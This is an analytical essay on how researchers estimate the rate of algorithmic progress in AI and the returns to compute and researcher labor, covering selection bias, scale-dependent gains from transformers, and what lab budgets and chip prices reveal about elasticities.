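Researchers estimate the rate of algorithmic progress in two main ways. In the simpler one, which Ho calls "lines on a graph", they pick a level of capability and track the least training compute that any model needed to reach it. If the first model to reach the level used 10^25 operations and another matched it a year later with 10^24, efficiency rose tenfold in that year.

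Few models reach any given level of performance, so one unusual pair can dominate the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. The choice of level matters just as much. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on an image recognition test halved every 7.7 months (about threefold a year), while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months (about 250,000-fold a year).

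Averaging over many levels reduces the noise, but the result then depends on the averaging method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew a line for each capability level through models released from 2023 to 2025. The median line implies 16-fold progress a year, and a weighted average of the lines implies 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. The essay measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. Catching up can be easier than getting there first, especially for a developer that trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Analysts usually leave the large model's compute out of the small model's total, so training this way counts as a gain in efficiency.

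The other approach fits one statistical model to many AI models at once. In simplified form, the 2024 paper's equation is:

ln(loss) = constant − b·ln D − c·year

Loss measures a language model's errors in predicting text, and D is the amount of training data. The coefficient b measures how strongly loss falls as D increases, and c measures how much loss falls each year for models with the same amount of data. The ratio c/b converts a year of better methods into an equivalent increase in data. If b is 0.1 and c is 0.09, the ratio is 0.9, and a year of better methods reduces loss as much as training on e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as much data. The full equation also includes the size of the model and a minimum loss that no amount of training can remove.

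Fitting an equation uses all the data, but the result depends on the equation's form. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both this approach and direct comparisons of models. Ho lists its main statistical estimate as 6-fold a year, an alternative fit as 20-fold, and the direct comparisons as ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a central value of 10-fold.

Both approaches require knowing how much compute went into each model, but labs have mostly kept this secret since 2024. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point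 and added that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would leave the measured growth rate of efficiency unchanged, but an error that grew over time would distort it. For example, if public estimates were right for 2023 models but three times too high for 2026 models, and measured efficiency grew threefold a year, the true rate would be about 4.3-fold a year.

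Gains after pre-training are even harder to measure because labs publish little about the compute they use at that stage. Ho cites a rough estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. Labs may also tune models to do well on popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. Some of the measured gain also depends on training runs getting larger.

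### Selection bias

The simultaneity problem can also bias the measure of progress. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the statistical approach gives biased estimates if the amount of data and compute labs give a model depends on how good their methods are.

The 2024 equation assumes that all labs have equally good methods in a given year. Some labs have better methods than others, and this unmeasured difference could affect how much data they use. Labs with better methods might also have the staff and software to assemble larger datasets. The regression would then attribute the effect of better methods to data, so b would be too high and c/b would understate progress. Alternatively, a lab with better methods might stop at a modest dataset because its model is already ahead of the competition. In that case, b would be too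 low and c/b would overstate progress.

Whitfill simulated results to test the size of the effect, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The average estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much Whitfill assumed hidden quality varies between labs, so they are only illustrative.

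Evidence on the direction of the bias comes from experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, which rules out selection. In these experiments, b is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 paper. Since b is the denominator, Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that the paper overstated progress about ninefold. Dividing the logarithm of a threefold annual gain (1.1) by nine would leave a gain of only about 13% a year. Ho, a co-author of the original estimate, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

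Selection probably cannot explain the whole gap, though. Whitfill's formulas show that a correlation strong enough to push b down from 0.37 to 0.04 would also push c up, by an amount that depends on how fast datasets were growing. In the one-input version of the model, with an estimated rate of about 0.9 a year, the true rate would be negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. Datasets grew far faster than that, and algorithms did not get worse. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the range of model sizes in its data, and Whitfill also warns that the two kinds of estimate could differ for many reasons. A smaller selection bias could still matter, and its direction is uncertain.

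### The assumption of steady progress

To estimate what compute and labor each contribute, researchers need to see how the rate of progress changes when one of them changes. The 2024 equation cannot show this because it holds the growth rate of efficiency constant. Ho and Whitfill also assume constant growth when they divide growth rates, and Cunningham and colleagues defend the assumption as a reasonable benchmark for the period before AI did much of the research.

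Suppose a lab's efficiency doubled in a year when chips were scarce and rose 4.5-fold the next year, after a new cluster opened. The average is threefold a year, which hides the jump between the two years that is the evidence that compute mattered. If an analyst builds a yearly series from that average, the growth rate is the same every year, so a regression on compute and staff has no variation in it to explain, however many years the series covers.

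Ho and Whitfill also compare progress and inputs from different periods. The threefold estimate of progress covers 2012 to 2023, while the inputs cover 2022 to 2025. If progress was faster in the later period, their r is too low, because they divided an older, slower rate of progress by a newer rate of research growth.

There are signs that progress did speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which it attributes to reasoning models. Capability also depends on training compute, so this does not prove that algorithmic efficiency accelerated by the same amount. Even a well-measured acceleration would be a single event during which labs bought chips, hired people and adopted coding agents,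 so the effects of these changes would be hard to separate.

### Spillovers and paper counts

A lab's own staff and chips account for only part of the research behind its models. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information bypass layers of a network. The technique came from computer vision research and was later used in language models. Labs also learn from academics and from one another, so a lab that did little research itself could still show rapid progress.

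Leaving out this outside work probably makes r too low, because academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than the labs' have. Suppose outside research had half the weight in research effort and grew 20% a year. Total effort would then grow at 0.67 a year in logarithms instead of 1.15, and r would rise from 0.96 to 1.65. The omission can also distort the split between inputs. If academics with few chips come up with an idea and a lab with many chips develops it, the lab's records include the chips but not the academics' labor, so compute gets too much credit.

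Counting published papers is one way to include outside researchers. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on natural language processing and deep learning, and got a central estimate of r above 1 for language models, compared with just under 1 from OpenAI's inputs. But paper counts leave out work that labs keep secret and relevant papers in other fields, and broadening the search adds many papers unrelated to language models. Paper counts also leave out compute, as do the author counts in Erdil and colleagues' survey.

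The link between papers and human effort may be weakening too. In mathematics, the share of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI. If a similar change has occurred in machine learning, the number of papers could rise without a matching rise in the number of researchers.

The table lists the main series with the errors most likely to affect conclusions about compute and labor.

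| Series | Span and estimate | Likely error | Conclusion affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff at frontier labs | 2022–2025, two- to threefold a year | Includes non-research staff; omits data suppliers, AI agents and differences in skill | Return to research, and labor's contribution to it |
| AI chips sold worldwide | Since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year | Includes chips that labs never use; growth depends on the unit | Whether compute grew fast enough relative to staff to separate their effects |
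| Compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI | 2023–2026, about fourfold and threefold a year | Includes serving customers; ignores falling prices | Growth of experiment compute, and so r and compute's elasticity |
| Share of research compute outside final training runs | Single years, roughly 75–90% | Mixes experiments with synthetic data and unreleased models; no trend | Whether research compute is a good stand-in for experiment compute |
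| Training compute of released models | Few disclosures since 2024 | Public estimates for Claude typically too high | Rate of algorithmic progress, if the error changes over time |
| Algorithmic efficiency, pre-training | 2012–2023, threefold a year | Selection bias in either direction; assumes a constant rate | Return to research, and any attempt to link yearly progress to inputs |
| Algorithmic efficiency, all training | Recent years, tenfold a year (80% range 2 to 50) | Few comparable models; little data on training after pre-training | Return to research, by a factor of more than five across the range |
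| Published papers | Varies by field | Omits compute, secret work and ideas from other fields | Return to labor, which takes credit for compute |

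## How much measured progress comes from larger training runs?

Part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from growth in training compute, which rose along with experiment compute and staff. Some methods save a larger fraction of compute in large training runs than in small ones. If a lab adopts such a method and then scales up its runs, measured efficiency keeps rising even if nobody improves the method.

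### Two loss curves with different slopes

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they measure capability and training compute, and attribute any capability gains that compute doesn't explain to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues write the conventional model as C = A·T, where C is an index of capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so A is C/T. Economists estimate productivity growth the same way, as the part of economic growth that labor and capital don't explain.

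Dividing C by T works if a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in every training run. In the table below, the fraction saved grows as training runs get larger. The model's loss falls by 10% from each row to the next, which takes ten times as much compute with the old method and five times as much with the new one.

| Loss | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Apparent efficiency gain |
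|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 3.2 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| 2.9 | 1,000 | 125 | 8 |

Suppose a lab switches to the new method and then makes its training run five times larger every year, with no other changes. An analyst who compares its models with the old method will find that efficiency doubles every year, while one who compares them with the new method will find no progress. If the training run had stayed the same size, both would have found no further progress after the switch.

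### What the experiments found

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether something like this happened with language models. The study set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. That total comes from the 2024 paper that produced the usual estimate of a threefold gain per year.

They began with ablations on a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In each ablation, they replaced one component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) by 1.67, and a change in how the network normalizes its internal signals by 1.87. Changing the learning rate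 schedule had almost no effect.

The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. When the researchers compared a modern transformer directly with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, would bring the total to about 76-fold, still almost 300 times too small.

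The next experiments varied the amount of compute. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the results for each type. The part of the loss above the minimum that no model can get below was proportional to compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs and compute^(−0.093) for transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer that used about 10^15 operations, and 29 times as much to match one that used about 3×10^16. In an earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI's Anson Ho discussed in February 2026, these multiples were 6.3 and 26.

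Most other innovations did not change the slope much. When the researchers undid four improvements made since 2017, the exponent moved only from −0.093 to −0.089. The other large scale-dependent change was a correction to how labs divide compute between model size and data. Labs following the earlier "Kaplan" rule made their models too large and trained them on too little data, which wasted little compute in small runs but a lot in large ones. The "Chinchilla" rule, published in 2022, fixed this.

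Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the size of a typical notable training run in 2023, about 10^22 operations. The shares below are based on the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
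| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of what the researchers could explain. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own tests (*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025). In a small model, the innovations they classed as compute-dependent had no effect or slightly reduced performance, while the others helped at every scale.

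Measured progress is much smaller if compute is held constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares two projections from the earlier version of the Gundlach paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the historical growth in compute, but only 155-fold with every training run fixed at 10^18 operations, which is about half as much on a logarithmic scale. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers.

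### Progress at a fixed size

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a separate check. Contestants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using the same data and the same eight chips. Since the model stays small, larger training runs can't contribute to the gains. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates from the competition's records that the number of operations needed to reach the target loss fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026.

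The earlier paper implied almost the same rate, 1.58-fold a year at 10^18 operations, but that rate covers 2012 to 2023 and depends heavily on the switch to transformers, which the speedrun excludes because its baseline is already a transformer. The two agree less closely for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, when the paper predicts a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suggests that the contestants found some tricks that only work on this benchmark, and that the paper probably missed some real innovations.

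### Weaknesses in the evidence

The main weakness is the extrapolation. Ho pointed out that the original experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions extended to 10^23, a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in slope produces a large error in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, shifts the total gain from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. The version they presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 put the total at 6,930-fold, and revisions to the analysis have since halved it.

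The statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than 25% of the gap, but it doesn't include mistakes in how the researchers set up the models. Labs have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might have a steeper curve. The Chinchilla gain comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that labs followed the Kaplan rule, which is unknown for many models.

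The size of the total is therefore very uncertain. The finding that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs is better supported, since it already appears within the range of the experiments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that too few released models allow comparisons across several orders of magnitude of compute, so data from them can't resolve this uncertainty.

Another weakness is that the experiments used the same training data throughout, so they could not measure the effect of better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 operations per run. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score on a set of fairly easy tests 12.0-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year,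 or about 15-fold in six years, far less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate effects would give.

These results may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have room to learn from messier text. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. An improvement like this would look smaller as labs scaled up, whereas the improvement from transformers looked larger.

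The experiments also leave out post-training, the source of much recent progress. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably depends on scale, since a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Ho also observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

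The paper may have underestimated scale dependence for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. It assumes they give a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

### Would research adapt if compute stopped growing?

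Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show what scale-dependent progress could mean for a lab that cannot get more chips:

C = min(A, T)·T

Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, so capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because the lab lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T raises capability to 400. Efficiency, conventionally calculated as C/T, then rises from 10 to 20 even though the algorithms are the same. In this model, a lab with fixed training compute would gain nothing from automated researchers, however much they increased A.

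The same paper also gives a more optimistic explanation of the historical pattern. Labs may have found methods that work well at large scale because they were scaling up. A lab with little compute has no reason to look for an algorithm that helps only in training runs larger than it can do, and no way to test one. If training compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic labs already do. Economists call it directed technical change when people's current or expected inputs influence which improvements they look for.

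*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* raised an early form of this idea in 2022. Some algorithms are better at any scale, while others are adaptations to new hardware. A method with high overhead can be worse on small problems and better on large ones, so people may reasonably keep using the alternative until they have enough compute. The Chinchilla correction fits this description. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, points out that the Kaplan error didn't matter much until training runs became very large, and that researchers found it soon afterwards. Finding it also took many expensive runs, so the growth in compute made the correction more useful and easier to discover.

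*Rethinking LLM Advancement* predicts that research will shift toward compute-independent methods if hardware stops improving. Ho is more sceptical, because innovations that greatly improve performance without more training compute would have been valuable all along, and labs haven't found many, which suggests they are hard to find. The speedrun shows that people who focus on a small model of fixed size can keep improving it, but it doesn't show how fast a frontier lab would progress if its entire staff did the same.

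The historical record doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because training compute kept growing. Both imply that scaling contributed to past progress. But if good small-scale methods are rare, progress at fixed compute would be slow, whereas if labs had little reason to look for them, research could achieve more at small scale than past progress suggests.

### What this does to the estimates

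A simple way to include scale dependence is to write measured efficiency as A·T^s, where A now excludes gains from scaling and s measures how strongly the gains grow with training compute. In growth rates:

g(measured) = gA + s·gT

Suppose measured efficiency triples every year, a logarithmic rate of 1.1, and progress at a fixed scale is 1.6-fold a year, a rate of 0.47. Growth in training compute then accounts for the other 0.63, or 57% of measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1-fold annual growth in training compute, a logarithmic rate of 1.41, which makes s about 0.63/1.41, or 0.45.

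This also lowers the return to research. With Ho and Whitfill's input growth rates and an elasticity of 0.67 for experiment compute, r falls from 0.96 to 0.41, and the return to labor alone falls from 0.32 to about 0.14. These figures assume that the small-scale rate also applies at the frontier. A new architecture could produce a much larger gain in a run of 10^25 operations than in one of 10^18, so the return to research may depend on how much training compute a lab already has.

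Credit for the transformer can't be divided uniquely between research and compute, because researchers had to invent it and most of its advantage over the LSTM would not have appeared without larger training runs. Forecasters can do without such a division, but they need to estimate how much more progress additional research would produce at a given level of training compute. The conventional calculation overstates that amount if scaling produced part of the measured gain.

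Scale dependence also biases estimates of the split between compute and labor. Suppose an analyst has enough independent variation to regress the log of measured efficiency on ln K and ln L, but leaves out ln T. The estimated coefficient on experiment compute will on average equal:

bK + s·δK

Here bK is the true effect of experiment compute, and δK is how much ln T rises with ln K when staff is held constant. The formula for labor has the same form. Suppose the true effects are both 0.3, s is 0.45, and training compute followed experiment compute more closely than it followed staff, with δK = 0.8 and δL = 0.2. The regression will give 0.66 for experiment compute and 0.39 for labor. It overstates both effects and makes experiment compute look much more important than labor, even though their true effects are equal.

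The bias can also be downward. If a lab takes chips from experiments for a large final run, T rises as K falls, so δK is negative and the regression would underestimate the effect of experiment compute.

One remedy is to add training compute to the regression, as Whitfill and Wu do in one version of their estimate from chip prices. This makes collinearity worse, because the regression must then separate three variables that grew together instead of two. The selection bias Whitfill described would also remain, so the regression could attribute some of the benefit of good algorithms to training compute.

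## What does the split of lab spending reveal?

Researchers can estimate compute's output elasticity, εK, from a lab's accounts, without any record of past progress. If a lab divides its research budget optimally between chips and people, the fraction it spends on chips, called compute's cost share, equals εK. The method needs only one year of accounts, so collinearity isn't a problem, but it relies on strong assumptions about how labs spend.

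### From spending to elasticities

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on experiment compute and $700 million on researchers. Adding 1% to its compute costs $10 million, while adding 1% to its staff costs $7 million. If the lab could get more research by spending less on chips and more on people, it should shift money until an extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort either way. At that point, 1% more compute adds 10/7 as much research effort as 1% more staff, because it costs 10/7 as much. The two elasticities sum to 1, so they are 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for staff, the same as their shares of the budget.

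Cunningham and colleagues give the general proof. A lab wants to reach some level of research effort as cheaply as possible. If pK and pL are the prices of compute and labor, two equations (the first-order conditions) hold at the cheapest mix:

pK = μ·∂R/∂K  and  pL = μ·∂R/∂L

Here ∂R/∂K is the extra research effort from one more unit of compute, and μ is the cost of one more unit of effort, which is the same whichever input the lab uses to get it. Multiplying each price by the quantity bought gives the lab's two bills, and compute's share of the total is:

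SK = (∂R/∂K)·K / [(∂R/∂K)·K + (∂R/∂L)·L]

With constant returns to scale, doubling both inputs doubles research effort, R. The denominator then equals R by Euler's theorem, so the right-hand side becomes (∂R/∂K)·K/R, which is the definition of εK.

The proof works for any smooth production function, including Cobb-Douglas and CES. It requires the lab to choose the cheapest mix of compute and labor for the amount of research it does, but that amount doesn't have to be the right one.

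### What the method assumes

Constant returns does no harm, since research effort is only an index, but each of the other assumptions could move the estimate.

The proof assumes that a lab can buy more of an input without changing its price. Nvidia's high profit margins don't violate this assumption, since the lab still weighs the price it faces. The assumption fails when the lab's own purchases move the price. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers earning $1 million each and has to raise everyone's pay by 0.5% to attract ten more. The ten hires cost about $15 million, or $1.5 million each, although average pay has barely changed. Applying this correction to the budget above raises the effective cost of labor from $700 million to $1.05 billion and lowers εK from 0.59 to 0.49.

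The lab must also be able to adjust both inputs freely, but labs sign contracts for chips years in advance, so their budgets partly reflect what they expected when they signed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 20 times its annual spending at the rate that Josh You estimated for the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so money is probably not what limits its research. If a lab can't get all the chips it would buy at the going price, chips are worth more to it than it pays, and the cost share understates εK. The share overstates εK if the lab can't hire people fast enough.

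Finally, research has to be the only purpose of the spending, but a lab's total payroll and compute bill also cover other things. Even a researcher's pay can also be meant to keep that person from joining a rival.

### OpenAI's budget

The technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. These are the sums in the example, so compute's share is 0.59. Ho and Whitfill got about 0.75 from a more careful estimate that counted only research staff, included pay in company stock and used a broader definition of research and development. They took the average of the two, 0.67, as their central value.

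Ben Cottier and colleagues estimate a similar split, with researchers' salaries making up around a third of the cost of training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite this estimate but still treat the labs' spending shares as unknown.

Compute's share of research spending depends heavily on which compute counts as research. The $1 billion figure excludes the $3 billion that OpenAI's accounts labeled as "training", most of which probably paid for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu's figures imply that about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024 went to work other than final runs. Combined with $700 million in salaries, that gives compute a share of 0.87. This estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out stock compensation and counts synthetic data and unreleased models as experiments.

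### An estimate from national statistics

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, arrive at a far lower number. They divided payroll by value added for the American "scientific research and development services" industry in 2017. Payroll was about 80% of value added, which leaves an elasticity of 0.20 for capital, compared with 0.45 for the economy as a whole. They avoided estimating the elasticity by regression because of the simultaneity problem.

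They then tested the figure against about five decades of data. Computing power per dollar doubled roughly every two years, while the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled every ten years. An elasticity of 0.2 would produce this five-to-one ratio of doubling times if nothing else changed. Their full model also includes the number of computer scientists and accounts for 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents.

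However, a close fit between series that all rise steadily is weak evidence, and the model fits measures of AI capability less well. Performance on machine learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing grew, which their compute series doesn't include. For instance, Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

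There are stronger reasons not to apply 0.20 to AI labs. Most of the industry does other kinds of research, and its capital includes buildings and laboratory instruments as well as computers. Value added also excludes services that a company buys from other companies, so chips rented from a cloud provider don't count as capital. Douglas and Verstyuk think 0.20 may be an upper bound, because their method counts the contribution of other inputs, such as energy, as part of capital's. But for a lab that rents most of its chips, leaving out cloud services is likely to matter much more.

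The table puts each share into the growth identity, with Ho and Whitfill's growth rates.

| Basis for the estimate | Compute's elasticity, εK | Return to research, r | Return to labor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research services industry, 2017 | 0.20 | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI 2024, salaries and "research" compute | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Ho and Whitfill's central value | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Ho and Whitfill's adjusted figure | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
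| OpenAI 2024, all R&D compute except final runs | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

The return to labor alone falls by a factor of almost eight from top to bottom. Even without the industry figure, OpenAI's accounts for a single year are compatible with returns to labor from 0.12 to 0.40.

### Newer budgets

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public contains much larger sums. Compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The trade magazine R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development expense for the same six months at $9.74 billion.

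Dividing the compute bill by the research and development expense would not give compute's share of research costs, because the compute bill includes serving customers. Assuming the research and development expense includes the research part of that bill, compute's share would be 0.46 if half the compute went to research and 0.69 if three quarters did. The remainder would not all be researchers' pay, since labs also spend heavily on data.

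Budgets from 2026 are also hard to split because the chips that run AI research assistants are counted as compute, although the assistants' work belongs with research labor. This problem hardly existed in 2024. According to Anthropic's figures for one week in July 2026, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of research compute. If all of that compute ran assistants, counting it as labor would lower a compute share of 0.67 to 0.59. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend on this inference compute.

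### Do labs spend where the returns are?

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, doubted that labs' budgets match what chips and people are worth to them. Kwa guessed that doubling the number of researchers would multiply Anthropic's output by 1.5, while doubling the number of chips would multiply it by only 1.18. The logarithm of the first gain is about 2.5 times that of the second, so a lab that met the assumptions would spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. Kwa estimated the actual ratio at about 0.28, roughly a ninth of that, and strongly suspected that one of the assumptions was wrong.

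Whitfill replied that the best available figures, OpenAI's $700 million and $1 billion, give a ratio of 0.7. That reduces the gap to about 3.5, which is still large. Whitfill accepted that the simple model of spending might be wrong for two reasons. A very fast-growing lab has costs beyond salaries because it has to recruit and train new staff. Chip sellers may also discount large orders, so an additional chip costs less than the average one.

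Both effects would make εK lower than compute's cost share, but they would have to be large. If additional chips cost 20% less than average, an additional researcher would have to cost 2.8 times the average salary to close a gap of 3.5. That is conceivable for a lab that doubles its staff every year. Closing a gap of nine would take about seven times the average salary, which is much less plausible. Whitfill also noted that the cost of rapid hiring may have mattered mainly from 2021 to 2024, so the bias could change from year to year. OpenAI's 2024 budget falls within that period.

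Kwa's numbers are guesses by someone outside Anthropic, so they can't show that the cost shares are wrong. Taken literally, though, they imply an εK of about 0.29 and a return to labor alone of about 0.80, two and a half times the figure from Ho and Whitfill's central value.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a weaker interpretation for labs that don't find the cheapest mix, in which the shares reflect what the lab believes each input is worth. Those beliefs are still informative, because people who run experiments every day know more about their value than outsiders do. But this interpretation still assumes that the lab can spend according to its beliefs. A lab that believed researchers were the better investment, but couldn't find enough good ones, would still spend most of its budget on chips.

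### Why one share cannot determine σ

Even a perfectly measured cost share would give only the current elasticity. In the CES function, this is:

εK = γK^ρ / [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]

At the start, K and L are both 1, so the cost share equals γ whatever the value of ρ. An analyst who observes a share of 0.67 can therefore set γ to 0.67 and match it with any elasticity of substitution, σ. The share gives the slope at one point on the curve of compute and labor mixes that produce the same research effort, but it doesn't show how sharply the curve bends, which depends on σ.

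The table shows what happens if such a lab gets a hundred times the labor with the same compute.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Labor's elasticity at the start | Research effort with 100 times the labor | Labor's elasticity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 times | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 4.6 times | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 16 times | 0.83 |

The returns to labor calculated from OpenAI's budget hold over large changes only in the middle row. All three labs would have started with identical accounts, so to estimate σ, an analyst needs to observe how labs change their mix of chips and people when the relative price of the two changes.

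## What do falling chip prices reveal about substitution?

Computation has become much cheaper over the past decade relative to researchers' pay. Labs should therefore have spent a growing share of their research budgets on chips if compute and labor are close substitutes, and a shrinking share if they are complements, since cheap chips are of little use without people to plan experiments for them. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used this logic to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, at four AI labs. The debate had previously relied on estimates from other industries, such as a figure of about 0.7 for American manufacturing.

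The estimate of σ from the same data depended on how compute was measured. Measuring it in raw operations gave 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. Measuring it in experiments near the size of the largest models gave −0.10, which makes them almost perfect complements.

### From relative prices to σ

Like the cost-share method, this one assumes that a lab chooses the cheapest mix of compute and labor for the research it wants to do. Whitfill and Wu separate this choice from the lab's larger decisions about how much research to do, how big a model to train and how many customers to serve. The lab can make those decisions for any reason, as long as it then does its research at the lowest cost.

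At the cheapest mix, the ratio of the two prices equals the ratio of what one more unit of each input would add. With the CES function, this gives:

pL/pK = [(1−γ)/γ]·(K/L)^(1/σ)

Here pL is the wage and pK the price of a unit of compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an equation that a regression can estimate:

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(γ/(1−γ)) + σ·ln(pL/pK)

The first term on the right is a constant, so σ is the slope of the line relating compute per researcher to the relative price. Neither algorithmic efficiency nor research effort appears in the equation, so the method avoids the problem of measuring progress.

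The table shows what happens when compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, for a lab that starts by spending equal amounts on chips and people.

| σ | Compute per researcher | Compute's share of the research budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% |
| 2 | 100 times | 91% |

The method still needs an assumption about biased technical change. If BK and BL are the productivity of compute and labor, the full equation has an extra term, (σ−1)·ln(BK/BL). The raw-compute version omits this term, which amounts to assuming that BK/BL stayed constant at each lab or at least did not move with prices.

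### Four labs over eleven years

Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. They list DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek for 2023 and 2024. These lab-years add up to only 25, and Whitfill and Wu do not explain the difference. All prices are in 2023 dollars.

| Variable | Source | Main assumption |
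|---|---|---|
| Labor, L | PitchBook headcounts, about one a year | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
| Training compute, T | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up for each year | No change in years without a major release |
| Experiment compute, K | One third of T | OpenAI's reported 2024 ratio of research to training spending applies to every lab and year |
| Wage, pL | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Where only salary is known, it is 40% of total pay |
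| Price of compute, pK | Rental rates at each lab's cloud provider, per operation | Guesses about which chips each lab used in each year |

Company accounts therefore cover 13 of the wage figures, about half. The rest are estimates for a mid-level research scientist.

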